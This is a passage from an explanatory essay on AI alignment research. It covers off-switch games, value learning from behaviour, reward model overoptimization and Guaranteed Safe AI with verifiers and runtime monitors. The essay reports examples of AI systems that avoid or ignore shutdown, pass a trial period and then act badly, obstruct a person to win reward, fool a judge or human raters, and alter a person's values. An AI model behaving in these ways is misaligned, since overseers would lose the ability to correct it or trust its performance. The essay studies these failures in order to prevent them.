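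Russell also held that the AI would eventually let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. In his account, it starts with a weak prior, which commits it to very little, and converges gradually. While it is still uncertain, the argument for deferring applies, which could give people time to notice that something is wrong. But Russell's reply works only if the person remains the AI's best source of information and the prior includes the truth. In a comment on the post with Freedman, Gleave accepts that deference may not matter once an AI has learned someone's preferences perfectly, but worries about an AI that is wrongly convinced. If it is sure that you love vanilla ice cream, it may conclude that you asked for chocolate because you were embarrassed about your plain tastes.

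### When the prior leaves out the truth

An AI can start out certain of something false. The robot revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility explains the evidence, so no evidence can raise a possibility whose prior is zero. If the robot's designers never considered that the action could do harm, and its prior allows only +10 and +5, it will interpret a hand reaching for the switch as a mistake every time.

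Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built small games to show how much harm such errors can do. In one, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. In one run in ten, the robot's code contains a sign error, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, so the person loses 50 in 5% of all runs, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person never gains more than 2 in a run, so their average result is negative under every possible strategy.

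Adding a shutdown option does not help, because the faulty robot values the risky action above shutting down. Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders prevents the losses, because the person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This earns 1 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth. But the losses return if the robot can take a route that avoids the point where it would receive a shutdown order.

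Checking the robot's understanding before trusting it may not catch such errors. Under one proposal, the robot follows orders for a trial period and acts independently only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey imagines a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person chooses the good one every time, so the robot predicts the choices perfectly, passes the test, and from then on performs the bad one.

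Carey chose the numbers to make the games fail, so the games show that a single error can remove the incentive to defer, but not how often this would happen. Gleave also notes that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. The objection is still strong, because an off switch is meant to work after the designers have made a mistake. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that developers can rigorously verify and that overrides the rest of the system. Even when the robot's reward or prior is wrong, it should have no incentive to damage or avoid the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one.

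*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies to an AI that is already trying to do what is best for a person, and that giving an AI that aim is an unsolved problem.

### When the agent sees things the person does not

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps the others. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. An AI has a piece of code that is either legacy or modern, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

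| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational person in half of all cases, because this raises the payoff they share.

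This is partly because asking conveys information. When the AI asks only about modern code, the person can tell from the question which code the AI has.

The AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks if the person can see only the first digit. If the person can see the whole number, the AI runs one of its two types of code without asking. This raises the average value from 1 to 1.33, but the AI now sometimes causes a loss of 2 that nobody had the chance to prevent. Letting the AI send longer messages can also make it defer less.

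They also found that more information can lead people to worse decisions if those people don't consider why the AI is asking. An AI that could choose what such people see might therefore have an incentive to show them less.

Garber and colleagues say the AI's failure to defer is a problem, even though it maximises the value to the person in all these games, because the payoff in a mathematical model may not capture everything the person cares about. Letting the AI act alone is then only as safe as the payoff is accurate, and the payoff is subject to Goodhart's law like any other proxy. They don't know how often real situations resemble their examples. The one-round game in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* is adapted from this one, but its agent defers because of its ranked objectives, not because it is uncertain.

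### What researchers have built

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used the building game Minecraft to set up a task where a person builds a house and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup>. The shared reward rises by one point for each block correctly placed or removed and falls by one point for each mistake.

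The standard algorithm PPO failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous. An assistant with that reward may gain by keeping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

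AssistanceZero separates predicting from choosing actions. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next. A search procedure based on AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level, then uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant. Models that chose nearly optimal actions were poor stand-ins for real players. The better of two such models finished 82% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. The best simulations combined planning with imitation of real players, using 18 recorded sessions with five people.

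The table compares the result with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate an expert human helper. The middle columns come from 1,000 games with the simulated person, and the last column comes from a study with real players.

| Helper | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the helper built | Real players' helpfulness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
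| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Players were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, so this supports the claim that learning from people follows from the shared reward. Laidlaw and colleagues hope their method will replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they did not compare the two, because the latter is hard to apply to the game. They measured helpfulness and did not test whether the assistant would let people switch it off.

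They also outline how to train language models in this way. One model would play a person with a task in mind. The assistant would talk to that model without knowing the task, and a third model that knew the task would judge the result. An assistant that only fooled the simulated person would get little reward. It could still get more reward by fooling the judge, so the plan moves the weak point from the simulated person to the judge.

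*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to existing language models without further training. Its system, REVOIR, has a model write several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better its action would be after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is better than acting at once. The off-switch game involves the same comparison, but without the penalty.

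On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a version that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted without asking. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly, and generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

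The users in these tests were language models too. REVOIR predicts their answers with a different user model from the one that simulates them, which makes the test somewhat more realistic, but it also relies on a language model to estimate user satisfaction. Results from both REVOIR and AssistanceZero show that uncertainty about goals can make an assistant more useful, but neither system was tested in a case where a person tried to stop it and its own estimate favored continuing.

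## What can be learned about values from human behaviour

A robot in an assistance game has to infer what a person wants from what the person does. But behaviour depends both on the person's values and on how they pursue them, which is affected by skill, habits, false beliefs and lapses of attention. An observer sees only the behaviour. For example, a parent who loses to a child at chess may have played badly or may have wanted the child to win.

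### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that even if people act perfectly, a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A reward function gives each action or outcome a number. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this is a rule of thumb.

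Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. Further observation can remove much of the rest. A commuter who always takes the motorway may like speed or dislike traffic lights, and seeing which route they choose during motorway roadworks helps to distinguish the two. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing agents at two different levels of patience, or in sufficiently different environments, resolves the ambiguity if their choices include a known kind of randomness.

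### When nobody knows how rational the person is

Those results assume that the observer knows how the person turns values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour π:

*p*(*R*) = π

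Suppose the observer knows π, which is what the person would do in every situation, and wants to find *p* and *R*. Every possible *R* fits π, because there is always a planner that turns that *R* into π. For example, one planner ignores *R* and produces π whatever *R* is.

For example, Maria takes her tablets every morning and skips lunch when she is busy. The table gives the value of each choice to her, with the alternative set at 0.

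| Explanation | Taking tablets | Skipping lunch | How she chooses | What a robot with her values would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | +1 | +1 | Picks the best option | Bring the tablets and cancel lunch |
| Perfectly irrational | −1 | −1 | Picks the worst option | Hide the tablets and bring lunch |
| No values | 0 | 0 | Follows fixed habits | Anything |
| A friend's explanation | +1 | −1 | Picks the best option, but forgets food when busy | Bring the tablets and lunch |

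All four explanations fit what Maria does. Watching her longer won't rule out the first three, because each can be extended to cover whatever she does next. If she loses her keys, for instance, the first explanation implies that she wanted to lose them.

The possible harm is large because, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the human's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

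### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Maria's behaviour is a million bits long. A few more lines of code turn it into the explanation "she wants whatever she does" or "she wants nothing and does this anyway". Every explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function reproduces her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. The absurd explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible. It also takes little extra code to turn the friend's explanation into its exact opposite, by reversing all her values and having her planner reverse them again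 before she acts.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for any programming language that can express such steps briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is noticeably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which behaviours are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include such details.

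This second step is weaker. A sensible explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity would favour the sensible one. But a brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a separate list of values, in which case the shortest description of behaviour need not contain one either. Even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, its margin over the one with exactly opposite values is small. If the two reversals add ten bits and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the opposite values are still about a thousandth as probable as the right ones.

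Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the first three rows of the table, but a combination of two of them could still meet the requirement. For example, Maria could want whatever she does in half of all situations and want nothing in the other half.

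### Assumptions that people share

People judge what others want and when they have made a mistake every day, and they often agree. Most would accept the friend's explanation of Maria at once. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the same theorem applies to human observers, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a machine learn people's values.

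One possible assumption concerns what happens inside the person's head. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent Bob is betting confidently, but she stays in the game. She may want money and have calculated that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read its code to see whether it based the choice on the cards or on Bob's manner. This works only if a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

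The obvious alternative is to watch Alice in a game where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that interpreting her behaviour there already relies on many assumptions about people.

A mostly correct guess about someone's values can also be dangerous if the machine can change the person. Suppose a robot can either serve Maria as she is, which is worth 10, or alter her so that she pursues something very easy to get. The robot assigns a 10% probability to the new pursuit counting as her real wish, in which case altering her is worth 100. Otherwise, altering her is worth 5. The expected value of altering her is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, which is more than 10, so the robot alters her even though it calculates a 90% chance that this is worse for her.

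### Small errors in the model of human behaviour

In practice, designers choose a model of how people act and infer values from it. The simplest assumes that people always act optimally. A common alternative assumes that they are noisily rational, so that better options are more likely but not certain:

probability of action *a* ∝ e<sup>β*Q*(*a*)</sup>

Here *Q*(*a*) is the long-term value of the action and β measures how consistently the person picks better options.

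Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless in each model. They found none for the optimal model, but an error in β is harmless in the noisy model. Suppose one option is worth 1 more than another and β is 1, so the person picks the better option 73% of the time. A machine that assumes β is 2 will infer a difference of 0.5. The wrong β halves all the differences but doesn't change which plans are better. An error in a similar setting is also harmless in a third common model, in which people value some randomness in their own actions.

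The noisy model also identifies the best actions when people make other kinds of mistakes, as long as they take the best action most often. It fails with Maria's lunches because on busy days her most frequent choice is a mistake.

Errors about patience are more serious. Models usually multiply a reward by a discount rate for each step of delay. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate assumed that a small error in this rate would have a small effect, but they later found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this is not guaranteed.

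An example based on theirs shows why. A student can take a job now, worth 0, or study for a year and then get a better job, worth 10. Studying is worth 0 in itself and the student's discount rate is 0.90, so choosing to study has a total value of 9. A machine wrongly assumes a rate of 0.91.

| Reward function | Studying | Later job | Total at 0.91 | Total at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 10 | 9.1 | 9 |
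| Inferred by the machine | −901 | 1,000 | 9 | −1 |

The inferred reward function fits the student's behaviour perfectly at the assumed rate but makes the opposite choice optimal at the true rate. If the designer can safely rule out rewards above 20 or below −20, the total at the true rate can't fall below 8.8 and the error hardly matters here. But this requires another assumption, that the true reward function lies within those limits.

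Errors about what people expect their actions to do are just as serious. Suppose someone crosses a slippery floor, where trying to step right is equally likely to move them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. A reward of +1 for each result has the same average as −1 for straight right and +2 for each diagonal, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns +1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

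Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all plans identically, to 1, for functions that rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. The standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error, however small, in the discount rate or in the expected effects of actions. Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be harmful. A person who picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like one who picks it 49.9% of the time, but their preferences are opposite.

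These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions can defeat a guarantee. They don't show how often a real system would infer something so wrong. They also don't show that it would behave badly in the setting where it learned, since the machine in the example still recommends studying as long as it uses 0.91.

### What happens when a system optimises a learned reward

The reward models used to train language models are also based on the assumption that people are noisily rational. The formula they use to predict which of two replies people will prefer is the noisy rationality model applied to two options. Because a reward model is a proxy, Goodhart's law applies to it.

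Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the standard of true quality and had it label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

One way to optimise is to generate *n* replies and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the average true quality then follows the curve

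*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance *d* measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the language model's usual ones, and *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. They fitted the curve using up to 1,000 replies and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*).

The table shows the first curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration.

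| Replies to choose from | Distance *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy score keeps rising as the true quality falls. Random error in the scores would only slow the improvement, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

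Larger reward models and more data improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The usual penalty on distance from the starting model had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculated that periodically training a new reward model on fresh judgements should help, but did not test this.

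Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for reply length did not eliminate the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Later work made it clearer how far developers can safely optimise. Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the average gain in true quality in a simplified model:

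gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the permitted distance from the starting model (the equivalent of *d*²), σ is the spread of true quality among replies, and *p* is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If σ is 1 and *p* is 1%, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.9, and 300,000 allow at most 4.2. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than 50%. A developer with 3,000 comparisons gains nothing by raising *K* much above 4, and risks making the replies worse.

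To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a model with 70 billion weights as the standard of quality and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The proof of the rule assumes that the quality of each reply is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about other replies. Real reward models generalise between similar replies, so the good fit is better evidence for the rule than the proof is.

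Their review of earlier work also covers ways to reduce the damage, such as combining several reward models or estimating quality cautiously. They warn that in a related model by Marklund and colleagues, also from 2026, an agent that optimises for consequences over a very large set of outcomes has a high probability of doing catastrophically badly.

Both experiments that used a larger reward model as the standard of quality treated its scores as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can differ from what people want. In an earlier experiment, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More comparisons of the same kind would not have corrected this, because the people making them were fooled the same way each time.

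### Whose values the system learns

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply *A* and 40% prefer reply *B*. A standard reward model gives *A* a score about 0.4 higher, as it would for a single person who chooses *A* 60% of the time. A system that always picks the higher-scoring reply never gives the minority the reply it prefers. Adding up everyone's rewards is one alternative, but it makes errors in β matter again. If a machine infers reward differences half their true size for one person, that person's preferences count half as much in the total.

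People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, which makes shared assumptions harder to find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even one person's account of their own values can depend on the order in which they answer questions.

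### What designers still have to decide

If a system learns values from human behaviour, its designers don't have to list everything people care about, but they still have to specify assumptions. They can test some of these against evidence better than others.

| Assumption | Can evidence show that it is wrong? |
|---|---|
| Which behaviours count as mistakes | Not without other assumptions about people |
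| Which values are possible | Sometimes, when no value on the list fits the behaviour |
| How patient people are, and what they expect their actions to do | Partly, through experiments that vary delays and outcomes |
| How far to optimise the learned reward | Yes, if reliable judges assess new outputs |
| Whose choices count, and how much | No, because this is a moral and political choice |

Errors in the first row are the hardest to notice, because a system that treats Maria's forgetfulness as a wish can still predict her behaviour perfectly. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other sources of information, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward. A designer who follows this advice still has to decide what the other sources show about people's values and which errors to allow for.

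## Proofs about an AI's effects on the world

A system that learns people's values depends on assumptions that people can only partly check against evidence. Another approach, which doesn't require knowing what an AI values, is to treat the AI as untrusted and let it carry out a plan only after someone has proved that the plan's effects will be acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen colleagues, turns this idea into a framework.

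### The three parts of the framework

A world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification, according to the world model.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks what the AI proposes to do. A readable model of the AI's surroundings may be easier to build than a readable AI. The paper compares this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well, but it leaves open whether the same is true in each field.

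The paper's definition of a guaranteed safe system has three conditions. The specification must express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The world model should cover every future effect of the system and its surroundings that is relevant to the specification. The last condition is the hardest to confirm, because nobody can check the model for an effect they haven't thought of.

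The formal version starts with a policy π, which is a rule that chooses each action from everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model *m*, the specification ψ and the verifier *V* are then functions:

*m*(state, action) = a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation

ψ(π, *m*) = a number from 0 to 1

*V*(π, *m*) = a set of possible values for ψ(π, *m*)

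The system is guaranteed safe if *V*(π, *m*) lies in a range people have decided to permit. For example, if ψ is the probability of avoiding an accident, they might permit only values above 0.999.

The world model gives a set of distributions so that it can represent two kinds of ignorance. Someone who rolls a fair die doesn't know the result but knows the odds. If the die may be loaded, they don't know the odds either, and the set can include a distribution for each way of loading it.

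The policy need not be the whole AI. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple, who posts online as "davidad", describes an earlier version of the plan in which a superintelligent AI designs a much smaller network to act as the controller. People accept the small network only if the AI also shows that the network meets their specification.

### One proposed action

Suppose an AI manages the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank holds 100 cubic metres and the gauge reads 60. The AI proposes to run the pump at full speed for 10 minutes.

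The specification requires the level to stay between 20, the reserve for fighting fires, and 100. The world model makes three claims:

- The gauge is accurate to within 2 cubic metres.
- At full speed, the pump adds between 2.9 and 3.1 cubic metres a minute.
- The town uses between 0.5 and 2.5 cubic metres a minute.

The verifier combines these claims. While the pump runs, the level rises by at least 2.9 − 2.5 = 0.4 cubic metres a minute and at most 3.1 − 0.5 = 2.6. After 10 minutes it can't be higher than 62 + 10 × 2.6 = 88, and it can never be below 58. Both figures are within the limits, so the pump starts.

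If the AI proposes 20 minutes instead, the highest possible level is 62 + 20 × 2.6 = 114. The tank might overflow, so the verifier rejects the plan, whether it was a mistake or a deliberate attempt to flood the street.

### Writing the specification

A specification sets limits, unlike a reward, which gives the AI something to maximise. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, describes the usual aim as marking the conditions a system must not enter and stating its task separately (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). This requires much less of designers than giving a full account of human values would.

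Goodhart's law still applies if the specification uses a proxy. For example, if the tank's specification covered the gauge reading instead of the water, a plan that jammed the gauge at 60 would pass.

Designers can sometimes avoid the hardest definitions by specifying how the whole system must behave. For example, nobody can define mathematically which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision. This doesn't help with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges both problems.

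The paper sketches eight applications, and their specifications differ greatly in how close they are to mathematics. The specification for translating a program into another programming language requires that the two programs do the same thing and that the new one not contain certain kinds of security flaw. The specification for stabilising the climate requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, which somebody would still have to define in terms a computer could check.

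### Why a vague model can support a proof

The model of the tank gives only limits on how much water the town will use, and the proof holds for any amount within them. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, because it includes everything that can really happen and usually some things that can't. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees. A proof can rely on this if it is true, even though it doesn't give the exact temperature.

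The same method can cover people. A model can list a range of possible behaviours for a driver, rather than predict one, and the verifier then has to check the plan against each.

A vague model makes the verifier reject some safe plans. On an ordinary day the town uses about 1.5 cubic metres of water a minute, so the 20-minute plan would have left the tank at about 90. The verifier rejected the plan because the model also allowed for a day when hardly anyone used water. A model that allowed for anything at all would be sound, but no plan would pass.

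According to davidad, the approach is most likely to fail through paralysis of this kind, in which the AI does nothing. That is a mild failure if people can manage without the AI. In the same exchange Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, worried that a specification might keep the risk of catastrophe below one event per thousand years, yet most ways to satisfy it might still be very bad for people.

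The main dispute is over whether models of complicated settings can be both sound, meaning right every time, and precise enough to be useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, called the idea "risible" in a comment on Ammann's post. As evidence that simplified models can be useful, Ammann cites, among other examples, a table tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but simulating it as three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. A robot can win most of its games with a model that is sometimes wrong, so this success doesn't show that the model was sound, and Ammann notes that the springs came with no certified limit on their error.

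### How strong the guarantee is

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each part of the framework by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model and leaves assumptions about the world implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can see. Level 3 consists of models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, even if machine learning helped to produce them. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

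Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. "The controller never asks the pump for more than its maximum speed" could reach level 5, but "The tank never overflows" could not, because only the first is limited to what the controller sends.

Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. Level 7 would encode everything that people might want, in every context. Level 6 covers broad safety properties that take a lot of work to express formally. A lower level is enough for the water tank.

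Verifiers run from 0 to 10. The table shows what some of the levels would tell the operator of the tank.

| Level | What the verifier does | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs whatever tests its designers think of | These tests caused no overflow |
| 4 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause an overflow | The search found none |
| 6 | Runs a search that would cover every case if it never stopped | An estimate that becomes correct eventually |
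| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered so far | How much remains unchecked |
| 9 | Calculates a sound bound | The chance of an overflow is at most 0.1%, if the model is right |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read | The same, and the operator can check the reasoning |

The paper classes guarantees as strong from level 8 upward. Its definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser, because it also includes estimates that become correct only in the long run, as at level 6. Ammann accepts that such an estimate can't be trusted at any given moment, since the search may not yet have found some way for the system to fail. A system could therefore meet the definition while its operators had no reliable estimate of the risk.

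A high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. A level 10 proof based on a level 1 simulator is flawless, but it applies only to the simulator. A single system can also mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and much weaker ones of the people around it.

### When the model may be wrong

If a world model may contain errors, the proof supports a weaker claim about the real world. The paper gives a simple formula for how much weaker. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps. Then

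probability that the system really meets the specification ≥ (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table uses ε = 0.0001, or one chance in 10,000, and assumes one step a minute. In the last column, a monitor catches 99% of the model's errors before they do harm, which lowers ε to 0.000001.

| Steps | Time | Minimum probability | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under 2 hours | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | About 17 hours | 0.90 | 0.999 |
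| 10,000 | About a week | 0.37 | 0.99 |

The proof is equally valid in every row. These figures are lower limits, and the true probability may be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm.

The formula holds only if the limit ε applies at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If the limit applies only to each step taken on its own, the minimum is 1 − *n*ε, which is 0.90 after 1,000 steps and zero after 10,000.

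Someone also has to estimate ε, and an error rate measured on ordinary plans may be far too low. By Goodhart's law, an AI that searches for plans the model rates highly will tend to pick ones that exploit the model's faults. A related worry is that an AI could work out from people's best theory where real physics must differ from it. In an earlier comment, davidad accepted that such gaps might need fixing but guessed that there weren't many.

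### Monitors, backups and short horizons

A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens. In the model, the tank's true level must rise while the pump is running, and gauge errors can make it appear to fall by at most 3.6 cubic metres in a minute. If a water main bursts and drains 10 cubic metres a minute, the reading drops by about 7. The monitor then detects that the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies.

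A guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor checks some of them while the system runs, so monitoring is useful even to someone who believes the guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but argued, in the comment on Ammann's post, that it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee, which is not entirely right. A monitor can only catch errors that show up in its measurements before the harm is done, so a gauge that measures the water level, for example, won't detect contamination.

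When the monitor finds an error, something else has to take over, because many systems can't just stop. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car in traffic. The car needs a simpler backup controller with fewer requirements, such as avoiding a collision while it pulls over. The backup also needs its own world model, which should rest on fewer assumptions about the surroundings than the main one, so that a single false assumption doesn't make both controllers fail.

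The backup also makes the main controller easier to verify. Ammann describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier only has to prove that the backup will still be able to rescue the system a short time from now, rather than that the AI's whole plan is safe.

Suppose the tank's backup controller can switch the pump off, but the pump takes two minutes to stop. The level can rise by up to 5.2 cubic metres in that time, so the backup has to take over before the level passes 94.8. Each minute, the verifier checks whether two more minutes under the AI's control could take the level past that point. They can't if the gauge reads 87.6 or less. On an ordinary day, the AI can therefore run the pump for 19 of the 20 minutes it asked for, although the verifier had rejected the full plan. The specification and the world model haven't changed, but the AI gets more freedom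 because the verifier uses new readings instead of assuming the worst about all 20 minutes at the start.

A short horizon also limits how far uncertainty can grow. In some systems, a small error in the starting measurements keeps doubling. An error of 0.01 that doubles every minute reaches about 10 after 10 minutes and more than 10,000 after 20.

Shortening the horizon helps only if the break between periods brings new measurements or a chance to stop. Otherwise, a thousand proofs of 10 steps each cover the same 10,000 steps as one long proof, and the formula gives the same 0.37. In Dalrymple's earlier plan, each top-level AI would run for a few days, and human operators would then decide whether to use it again. Collman asked whether this abandons any guarantee about what happens after the period ends. For example, the system's plan could keep the tank within its limits all week but wear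 out the pump by the following Monday. Designers can require the system to end each period in a recoverable condition, but they then have to define what counts as recoverable.

### Whether proofs can reach the physical world

Andrew Dickson, one of the two critics whom Ammann answers at length, argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Dickson's main example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its software would run as designed. The proof did not cover the landing, and the software could still have failed because of a short circuit or a faulty transistor. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would then lower the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

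The example shows how little existing proofs cover, but not that broader ones are impossible, because the engineers weren't trying to prove that the landing would succeed. To attempt that, they would have needed trustworthy limits on the wind, the strength of the parachute and the failure rate of each part. Even then, they could only have proved a bound on the probability of failure.

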